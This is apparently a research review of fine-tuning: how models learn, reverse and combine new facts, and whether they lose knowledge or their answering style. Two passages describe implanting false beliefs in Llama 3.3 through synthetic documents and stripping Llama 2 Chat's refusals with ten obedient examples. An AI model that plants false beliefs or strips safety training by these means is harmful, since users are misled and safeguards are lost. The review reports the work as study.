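The reversal curse does not apply to facts in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then tested it on multiple-choice questions. With the invented celebrities in the prompt, the model got almost every reversed question right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to favour the names that came at the end of training sentences, and these were always the wrong answers.

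Fine-tuning did better when the facts were connected. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects and replaced the important words with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". Models fine-tuned on articles about this hierarchy scored above chance on reversals. Other facts could help them find the answer, just as knowing that eagles have wings makes it easier to guess that they are birds. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better overall, though it hardly helped with kinds of animal that had only one fact in the text.

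The researchers then had a language model write out what followed from the training text, and added this to the fine-tuning data. The additions included rewordings, reversals, and conclusions drawn from several documents. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset closed most of the gap and often beat putting the original text in the prompt.

Adding reversed sentences to the training text is a practical solution, but the reversed questions then test recall of those sentences. The model has not necessarily become better at reversing facts by itself.

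### Facts in new situations

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, report the best evidence that facts learned in fine-tuning can affect a wide range of a model's answers. They taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had a language model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

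The researchers tested whether the model would use the false fact without a reminder. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model's answers were generally consistent with the false fact. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

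The researchers also challenged the model, either by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against it for four turns. The model usually kept to the false fact and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. When the researchers put the false fact in the prompt instead, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that alters selected weights directly, did poorly on nearly all the tests.

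Models applied very implausible facts less consistently across different kinds of question. After training on 40,000 documents, one model used the false rule that gravity weakens with the cube of distance to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept facts listed in their prompts. These models held to the facts more firmly than ordinary models given the same prompts, but abandoned them more easily when repeatedly challenged than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

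These experiments show that fine-tuning can do much more than teach a model to repeat a sentence. However, the documents described a whole world and could spell out many consequences of the false fact, so the model may have already read about some of the situations in the tests. The method also needs a lot of text. At 10,000 documents per fact, teaching 1,000 unrelated facts would take 10 million documents. When training left out the ordinary web pages and the marker at the start of each synthetic document, the models tended to bring up the false fact in answer to unrelated questions.

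### Combining a new fact with a known one

Some questions require a model to combine two facts. If it learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and already knows that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, it should be able to say which language people speak in John Doe's city. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that models can do this. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B on such facts and had it rank possible answers to each two-step question. After training on where people lived, it ranked the right language at the top.

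They also taught facts that the model would need for the last step of the chain, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe". They then asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji, a temple in Tokyo, so the model had to identify the city as Tokyo before using the new fact.

The researchers froze some of the model's 32 layers during fine-tuning to find out where it stored the facts it used. The table gives the average number of wrong answers that the model ranked above the right one.

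| Layers frozen | New fact needed first (John Doe's city) | New fact needed last (the mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no training) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model could still state the new facts perfectly when either the earlier layers or the last few were frozen. But it could use a fact at the start of a chain only if it had stored the fact in the earlier layers, and at the end only if it had stored it in the last few. This makes sense because a model runs through its layers once, in order, for each token. If it works out "Tokyo" in layer 20, it cannot go back to layer 10 to look up a fact about Tokyo.

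*Dynamic Weight Grafting* gives similar evidence using a different method, which inserts selected fine-tuned weights into the original model. It describes how the model can either add the new information while processing the name or recall it at the last position before the answer. One of these is enough in some cases, but others require both.

Feng and colleagues' result is limited because the model ranked answers from a list, which is easier than producing them, and generalised only at certain learning rates.

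### Combining two new facts

Models do much worse when both facts are new. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, who was married to whom in an invented saga and where each spouse was born. They gave every question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, they also included two-step questions with answers in the training data, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to show the models how to combine the facts.

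The researchers then asked two-step questions about the other 243 couples. The models had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if allowed to write out the steps, because they could then use the spouse's name they had written to look up the city. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They could answer immediately if both facts appeared in the same training document, or if one of the facts was replaced with one they knew from pretraining. The second result fits Feng and colleagues' findings.

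Zhao and colleagues also found that models struggled to use fine-tuned facts in several steps of reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, examined the problem with real facts about biomedicine and academic research. They used six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which could answer only 4% to 6% of the questions about these facts before training. Each fact became a single question. The tests then combined facts in two ways:

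- *A chain.* The model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is present in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test asks which drug targets the proteins present in the embryo.
- *A shared entity.* The model learns that the protein albumin carries acitretin and also carries propiolactone. The test asks which protein carries both.

The researchers defined two measures. The accuracy gap is the difference at the end of training between accuracy on the trained facts and accuracy on questions that use them. The time lag is how much longer a model takes to use facts than to memorise them:

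$$\Delta A = A_{\text{recall}} - A_{\text{use}} \qquad\qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{use}} - T_{\text{recall}}$$

$T_{\text{recall}}$ is the first pass through the data after which the model can state all the facts needed to answer the combined question. $T_{\text{use}}$ is the first pass after which it answers that question correctly ten times in a row, with one test per pass.

The lag between memorising facts and being able to use them was measured by training a separate copy of a model on the facts behind each question. With LoRA, Qwen 2.5 3B memorised the facts after 10.9 passes on average and could use them to answer the question after 16.9, a lag of 6 passes. But it answered only 32% of the questions correctly at the end of training, which gives an accuracy gap of 68 points. The lag is averaged only over questions that the model eventually learned to answer, so it leaves out most of the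 failures. Full fine-tuning raised this model's accuracy to 61%, but didn't help the Llama models.

An organisation would normally teach many facts at once. The next table shows the biomedical results after LoRA training on 1,000 facts together. The "after copying" column comes from an experiment described below.

| Model | Recall | Chains | Chains after copying | Shared entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
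| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% |

On the academic facts, recall was at least 97%, accuracy on chains was 5% to 8%, and accuracy on shared entities was 93% to 98%. Some of the correct chains could be lucky guesses at common answers.

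The high scores on shared entities don't show that the models combined facts. A model that has learned that albumin carries acitretin can answer "albumin" without using any fact about propiolactone. In a chain, the answer to the question about the embryo is IGFBP3, which is wrong for the combined question, so the model has to use IGFBP3 to find the final answer.

### Copying a fact from one layer to another

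A chain could fail because the model has not really learned the facts, or because it cannot get them to the part of the network that needs them. Dai and colleagues tested this with a technique they call self-patching. As the model processes a question, each layer produces a vector for every token, and later layers build on it. Self-patching moves some of these vectors:

1. The researchers run the fine-tuned model on a chain question and save the vectors for the first entity ("embryo" in the example) after every layer.
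2. They run the model on the same question again. At a chosen target layer, they replace the entity's vectors with the ones they saved from a different layer, called the source.
3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers check the answer.
4. They repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

Qwen 2.5 3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 pairs. The copied vectors are the model's own response to the same question, so they add no outside information.

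Copying raised accuracy on chains by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2 across the six models and two subjects. The best layers to copy from were near the beginning or end of the network, and the best layers to copy into were in the middle. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning often stores a fact in layers that suffice for direct recall, but that the middle layers, which combine facts, don't receive it in time or in a usable form.

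This also helps to explain the time lag. In some successful runs, the researchers repeated the copying after each training pass. When Llama 3.1 8B had just memorised the facts, copying between some pair of layers already gave the right answer in 73% of these runs, but the model could answer without copying in only 12%. With further training, the information spread to more layers until the model could use it without copying. In failed runs, the spread stopped too soon. Once a model answers all its training questions correctly, its loss is close to zero, so further training changes it little.

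The scores after copying are an upper bound on what better routing could achieve. The researchers counted a chain as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, but nobody could choose the right pair for a new question without already knowing the answer. With over a thousand attempts per question, some successes will also be luck. As a check, the researchers copied vectors from unrelated questions, which raised accuracy for Qwen 2.5 3B from 11.4% to 18.4%, compared with 54.2% for the question's own vectors. But this check tried only one layer at a time, which allowed 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296, so it probably underestimates the role of luck.

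Some of the gain could also come from extra computation, because a vector moved from a late layer to a middle one passes through the layers in between a second time. But this can't explain why copying from early layers helped, since those vectors skip layers.

Another experiment by Balesni and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the storage explanation. They trained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in its first 12 layers and the birthplaces in the next 12, the order that a chain requires. The model still did little better than chance. This training also weakened its recall of the separate facts, so the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that storing facts in the right order is not enough.

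Dai and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method. While the model learns the facts, an extra term in the loss pulls the entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{middle}} - h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the entity's name, $h_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The late vector is a fixed target, so the term changes only the layers up to the middle one. The method needs no two-step questions for training and no copying afterwards.

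| Model | Chains, ordinary fine-tuning | Chains, with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Recall stayed at about 98% or higher. The improvement appeared in every model and with every random seed, so it is probably real. But the models still got more than 80% of the chains wrong. Asking Qwen 2.5 7B to write out its steps, which needs no special training, raised its accuracy from 12.4% to 39.0%.

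### Paris, Munich and the crab

The way a model represents its existing knowledge also affects whether new facts built on that knowledge carry over to related questions. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this by adding new facts to familiar geography. They assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned models to complete sentences about emblems in an imaginary novel, in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab. The training never mentioned continents. They wanted to know whether a model that had learned to match Paris and other European places with the crab would also match Munich with it.

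They repeated this for 70 relations, such as which region a town is in and which city a company has its headquarters in, using eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned all its training examples, but how well it extended the pattern to new cases varied greatly between relations.

The best predictor was how easily the original answers could be read from the model before fine-tuning. The researchers took the vector for each subject, such as Paris, and reduced it to 16 numbers, $z$. They then fitted a simple classifier, called a linear probe, which computes

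$$p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

The classifier scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the 16 numbers plus a constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If it can tell European from Asian places it did not train on, the model's knowledge of continents is linearly readable.

Within each model, linear readability correlated with success on new cases at 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 relations. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after adjusting for the model's ability to state the original facts, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in a large body of web text. The ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with an unadjusted correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. A model may therefore be able to say that Munich is in Europe but not use this fact when it learns about emblems.

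The models' mistakes followed a similar pattern. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich, for example, has treated Munich as an Asian city. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the mistakes. The original model's three highest-rated answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

A strong correlation is partly to be expected, because the probe learns to sort places into continents and fine-tuning teaches the model to sort the same places into the same groups under different names. The experiment also doesn't show that making a relation more readable would improve generalisation. Finally, it tests new facts about familiar subjects. A model's training data contains a great deal about Munich but nothing about a drug called zelmarin, so fine-tuning has no existing knowledge of the drug to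 build on.

### Better text or a different training method?

Dai and colleagues gave the models only one wording of each fact, so their results can't show whether richer text would have solved the problem. Other experiments suggest that more wordings alone would not. GPT-3 could not reverse facts even when given thirty wordings of each, and Balesni and colleagues' models, also given thirty, could not combine two facts without writing out the steps.

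Text that brings related facts together has worked better, both when Balesni and colleagues put two facts in one document and when Lampinen and colleagues added written conclusions to the training data. Synthetic data methods that describe how the entities in a document are related should help for the same reason. But in many of these cases the model may have read the answer in its training data. For a small catalogue this hardly matters, because a language model can write out every useful conclusion in advance. But 10,000 facts form about 50 million pairs, and although most pairs are unrelated, writing out every useful combination soon becomes impractical.

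Feng and colleagues found some evidence that training on the right text can teach a model to draw conclusions it has not read. They linked invented people to cities with a made-up verb, as in "John Doe dax Tokyo", and paired each city with an animal without telling the model. A second kind of sentence stated the conclusion that followed from the person's city, such as "John Doe wug the tiger". After training on both kinds, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could work out the right animal for new people from their cities alone. They did much worse if all the conclusions came before the facts in training. The researchers think a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on their consequences after the facts themselves, because it can then predict the consequences from what it already knows.

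To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the text and the training method in the same experiment. They could teach models several thousand invented facts using the same total amount of text, with one wording of each fact, many wordings of each, or documents that discuss related facts together. Some documents would state conclusions, but the researchers would search the training text to make sure that none of the conclusions in the test appeared there. They would train on each version with the ordinary loss and with a method such as Dai and colleagues', try a range of learning rates, and compare only models that recalled the separate facts equally well.

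If training on documents about related facts greatly improved accuracy on the untrained reversals and chains under the ordinary loss, organisations could rely on better text. If accuracy rose only when the text stated the tested conclusion, the model would be learning more facts to recall without learning to combine them. Immediate answers would then require a new training method that does much better than the 11% to 19% achieved so far with the extra loss term.

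## Whether fine-tuned models lose knowledge or their way of answering

Suppose a drug company fine-tunes a model on short questions and answers from its catalogue, and the model then does worse on general tests. The model may have lost knowledge, which the company would have to teach it again, perhaps from text the company doesn't have. Or it may now answer everything in one short sentence and so fail at tasks that need a page of working. The company could probably fix that much more easily, for example by adding some longer answers to the training data. In an intermediate case, a fact remains in the weights but the model no longer recalls it when asked.

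### From 190 words to 20

The most detailed evidence that fine-tuning changes how a model answers comes from *InstructReplay*. The researchers started with SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 Mini, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 9,600 question-answer pairs about energy and engineering, and another on 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles, which gave six fine-tuned models. The biomedical articles appeared between May and August 2026, after all three original models had been released.

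They then compared each fine-tuned model with its original on five general tests. Four require a written answer. For the fifth, MMLU, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options.

| Test | Average change in points | Range over the six models | Median answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 → 20 words |
| Mathematics | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 → 42 words |
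| Mixed reasoning tasks | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 → 54 words |
| Programming | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 → 23 words |
| MMLU (options) | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | none written |

Scores on the four written tests fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores hardly changed. The fine-tuned models gave short answers that resemble those in the training data, which averaged about 30 tokens. The original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens.

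One test prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words in lowercase. After fine-tuning on the biomedical facts, it wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This fails the test because it isn't a letter and starts with a capital, though the model can hardly have forgotten what lowercase letters are.

The researchers also trained models with other methods, which gave them 60 fine-tuned models in all. Models whose answers had shrunk more had also lost more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on the three tests they analysed. On individual reasoning questions that the original model had got right, the fine-tuned models failed 83% of the time when their answer was less than a quarter as long as the original's. They failed 15% of the time when the two answers were of similar length, and 46% when the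 new answer was much longer.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' success rate fell by 55 points or more on instructions about layout, or about the phrase an answer must begin or end with. It fell by only 11 points on instructions about length, such as writing a certain number of sentences, so word counts alone don't explain the failures.

Unreadable and shortened answers account for much of the loss but probably not all of it, so fine-tuning may have damaged more than the models' way of answering. On the reasoning tasks, the scoring program could not find an answer in 6% of the original models' replies and 45% of the fine-tuned models' replies. Where it found one, accuracy fell from 76% to 64%. The models also failed 27% of the questions they had previously got right when ordinary fine-tuning left the answer at about its original length.

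### Replaying the model's own answers

If short training answers change how a model responds to everything, regular practice at its old way of responding should prevent this. The remedy in *InstructReplay* works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once. They cover instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation.
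2. Each training step then uses equal numbers of new facts and saved answers.
3. On the new facts, the model trains in the usual way. On the saved answers, the loss penalises it for moving away from the original model's probabilities for each next token.

The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + 0.25\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect known facts, but applied it to the questions about facts themselves.

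The researchers changed one part of the remedy at a time to find out which mattered. In the table below, the gain is the increase in correct answers to 512 reworded questions about the new facts. The loss is the average decline on the five general tests, with any improvement counted as zero. Both are averages over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Training method | Gain on new facts | Loss of general ability |
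|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Penalty applied to the new facts' answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Penalty applied to text generated without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary training on other people's or models' answers to the general instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Ordinary training on the original model's answers to them | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Penalty applied to the original model's answers (full method) | 15.5 | 2.4 |

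The choice of replayed text made the largest difference. With the same number of replayed tokens, the loss fell from 9.2 points to 2.4 when the same penalty was applied to the model's answers to general instructions instead of text it had generated without a prompt. The penalty did poorly when applied to answers about the new facts, but that result is harder to interpret because it covered only about a tenth as many tokens.

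Replacing the penalty with ordinary training on the same saved answers made little difference. The loss was 3.1 points instead of 2.4, a gap that could be chance. Who wrote the answers mattered more, since the loss rose from 3.1 points to 7.5 when the models trained on the instruction dataset's answers instead of their own. The dataset's answers were also full replies to general instructions, but in a different style.

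LoRA halved the loss of general ability but learned only a third as many new facts as ordinary fine-tuning. For each point gained on the new facts, it lost about 2.7 points of general ability, compared with 1.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its answers to the instruction-following prompts also shrank to about a fifth of their original length, so training fewer weights did not preserve the original way of answering. The experiment used only one LoRA setting, with a rank of 16, and a different rank or learning rate might have given a better balance.

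The remedy prevents the damage instead of reversing it, so its success doesn't prove that the ordinarily fine-tuned models still had the abilities they seemed to have lost. The replayed instructions also resembled the general tests, and the researchers did not check abilities that the replay left out, such as refusing harmful requests or working with long documents. Ordinary fine-tuning used a single learning rate, so gentler settings might have narrowed the gap.

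### Larger models and other habits

Fine-tuning also changes how larger models answer. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on 60,000 examples, half general and half from either law or medicine. They then measured knowledge and reasoning, as well as habits such as how much a model writes, how many relevant points it covers and whether it uses lists or tables.

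The next table gives results after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data. Each figure is a percentage of the original model's score.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
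| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |

Knowledge and skills declined less than the length and formatting of answers. The decline in knowledge and skills came mainly from mathematics and programming, where a model has to write out a solution, so it may partly reflect a change in how the model answers. A lawyer might prefer shorter answers, but the Llama and Gemma models also left out relevant points and more often refused requests that lacked some detail.

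A general exam can miss changes like these. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data, the models changed about as much overall, although in different ways, so the legal content was not the main cause of the changes. The type of training mattered more. Preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one, changed the models much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Used after supervised fine-tuning, it raised Llama's instruction following from 13.5% below the original score to 1.7% below, and its coverage from 14.1% below to 4.8% above.

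This recovery suggests that the abilities had partly survived. But the preference data contained 126,000 examples, many of them general, so this training may have retaught some of the lost behaviour. LoRA did not avoid the trade-off here either, because higher ranks improved legal performance but also increased the damage elsewhere.

### Abilities that return

Better evidence comes from experiments that restore an ability without teaching it again. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), cited by Palit and colleagues, found that changing the prompt could bring back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Their explanation was that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt but does not remove its ability to do the original task.

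Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this kind of loss "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In one of their examples, Llama 2 7B Chat refused every harmful request in a test, but refused none after fine-tuning on ten examples that presented it as a completely obedient assistant. Training it on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have recreated the effect of the original safety training, which Zheng and colleagues estimate used more than 100,000, so most of that effect must have remained in the weights.

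They then tested factual knowledge, using a small model trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people:

1. They taught the model to answer questions about these people, and its accuracy reached nearly 100%.
2. They trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10%.
3. They retrained copies of the model for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half.

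After retraining, copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100% on that other half, and a copy from the end of training on the new people scored 96%. Without retraining, accuracy on the old questions had recovered only to about 20%. A model that had lost the old facts would have scored close to zero on the other half even after retraining, because the retraining data didn't contain those answers.

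The old and new questions had the same form, so shorter answers or a wrong format can't explain the collapse in accuracy. The facts were still in the weights, but the model no longer retrieved them. Freezing the layers nearest the input while the model learned about the new people raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. This was better than any other method tested that didn't use stored old data, but more than half of the answers were still wrong.

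Palit and colleagues' experiments suggest why facts can disappear and return in this way. They divided the possible answers into two groups and taught a small transformer new facts whose answers all came from one group. The model's recall of old facts with answers in the other group collapsed. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the model's output scores for those old facts, recall was almost perfect again, apart from a slow decline.

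The changes specific to each fact, which cause that decline, eventually exceeded the shared change. In the researchers' memory model, old facts whose answers belonged to the same group as the new ones wore away gradually, with hardly any collapse, and removing the shared change barely helped them. So a model can have some facts that it could easily recover and others that it has really begun to lose.

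### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Recent methods try to restore general abilities without retraining the fine-tuned model, and the one in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* needs no training at all. The fine-tuned model first answers the question. The original model then receives the question and this answer, and writes the final reply. It is instructed to treat the answer as helpful unless the answer contains concrete errors. Across 19 pairs of models, this closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities between the original and fine-tuned models and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning.

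Some of the failures the combined method corrected were clearly in how the models answered. Three models had been fine-tuned on English descriptions of meals to estimate nutrients, and one gave a carbohydrate figure in reply to "Hello, world!". The original models recognised when a request had nothing to do with food 98.8% of the time, the fine-tuned models 22.6%, and the combined method 98.0%. When the meal descriptions were in other languages, the share of replies in the right language fell from 77.3% to 1.9% after fine-tuning. With the combined method, it was 73.7%.

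However, the original model writes the final reply, so the method can restore an ability even if the fine-tuned weights have lost it completely. The general tests also covered following instructions, mathematics, reading and planning, but not recall of facts. An organisation using the method has to keep both models and run them one after the other for each question.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, kept the fine-tuned model and attached a small network with about 0.13% as many parameters. This network takes the model's internal vectors as input and corrects the last one before the model chooses a token. It also learns to switch off for specialist questions. To avoid training a new repair for every model, they built a second network that generates one from the average differences between the fine-tuned and original models' internal vectors on 150 general prompts.

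They tested the repairs on six models from specialist fields that had not been used to train the generator. With the repairs, the models' general scores reached 93.4% of the original models' average, and they kept 99.5% of their specialist performance. Such a small addition is unlikely to have supplied all of the general ability, so much of it probably survived fine-tuning. But the repair networks were trained on general examples with correct answers, so they may have added some of the missing ability.

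### How an exam can miss lost facts

Fine-tuning may still cause real factual loss. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, the main model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 points, mostly because similar new facts interfered with them. The test questions had the same short format as the training questions, so a change in answer length or layout can't explain the drop.

A stable MMLU score doesn't contradict this, partly because choosing an answer from a list is easier than recalling it. Palit and colleagues' memory model still ranked the right answer above the others in the same group for most of the old facts, even when recall was at its lowest. A multiple-choice test whose options all came from that group would have shown little loss. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that models could still recognise facts they could no longer state.

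The topics of the test questions matter too, because interference mostly damages facts that resemble the new ones. *InstructReplay* used 285 MMLU questions, five from each of 57 subjects. If 40 of those questions were close to the new material and a model lost ten percentage points on them, it would get four more questions wrong. Its score on the whole test would fall by 1.4 points, well within the range of changes that the researchers observed.

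Drops in MMLU scores are also hard to interpret. When SmolLM3 was trained on the dataset's answers to general instructions instead of answers it had written itself, its MMLU score dropped by 18 points in the engineering run and 12 in the biomedical one. Many of the dataset's answers began with an empty reasoning section. The researchers removed these sections and trained the model again, but the scores stayed low. They could not tell whether the style of the answers, their quality or a loss of knowledge was keeping the scores low.

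Averages can also hide losses behind gains. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore followed each question separately. They counted how many answers changed from right to wrong, and how many changed from wrong to right. Lucky guesses produce some of these changes, so they subtracted an estimate of their number:

$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

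Here $F$ is the share of questions that changed from right to wrong, $a$ is accuracy before or after training, and $k$ is the number of options. The fraction estimates the share of questions that the model first got right by guessing. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 10% of its answers change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The formula attributes the right-to-wrong changes on $0.3/3 \times 0.3$, or 3%, of the questions to guessing, which leaves a loss of about 7%.

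Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods. General models further trained on code or mathematics showed low to moderate losses in most subjects and few gains outside their speciality. Training models to follow instructions also caused low to moderate losses, which were highest in culture and general knowledge, but it produced substantial gains in mathematics.

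The losses were concentrated in culture and general knowledge, which suggests that some facts were lost, since a general problem with answer format should have affected the other subjects as much. But the tests required written replies, and Harmon and colleagues warn that a wrong answer may mean only that the test failed to bring out what the model knew. Some coding models put the answer inside a program, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. The researchers also sampled the answers with some randomness, so the answer to a question about a half-known fact could change from right to wrong even if training had no effect on that knowledge.

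### Recall, recognition and relearning

Researchers could distinguish lost knowledge from a changed way of answering by testing the same facts in several ways. They could start with a few thousand facts that a model reliably states, including some about subjects similar to the new material. Before and after fine-tuning, they would ask about each fact with and without answer options, requesting only a name to keep answer length fixed. They could also fine-tune a second copy on the same new facts, using answers as long as the original model's usual replies. If this copy did better on the general written tests than the copy trained on short answers, the difference would come from the manner of answering.

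Researchers would repeat Zheng and colleagues' recovery test on the facts the model now got wrong, retraining it on half of them and testing it on the other half. Finally, they would teach it the facts still missing and compare how many passes it needed with how many it needed for similar facts it had never known. Even a weak trace of a fact should speed up learning, as latent knowledge did in the experiment with medical codes.

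| Test of an old fact after fine-tuning | Only the manner changed | Stored but hard to retrieve | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the name alone | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Asked with answer options | Right | Often right | Near chance |
| Asked after retraining on other old facts | Right | Usually right | Wrong |
| Taught again | Not needed | Learned quickly | As slow as a new fact |

A single fine-tuned model would probably have facts in all three columns. The most useful result would be the share of facts in each column, measured separately for facts that resemble the new material and facts that don't.
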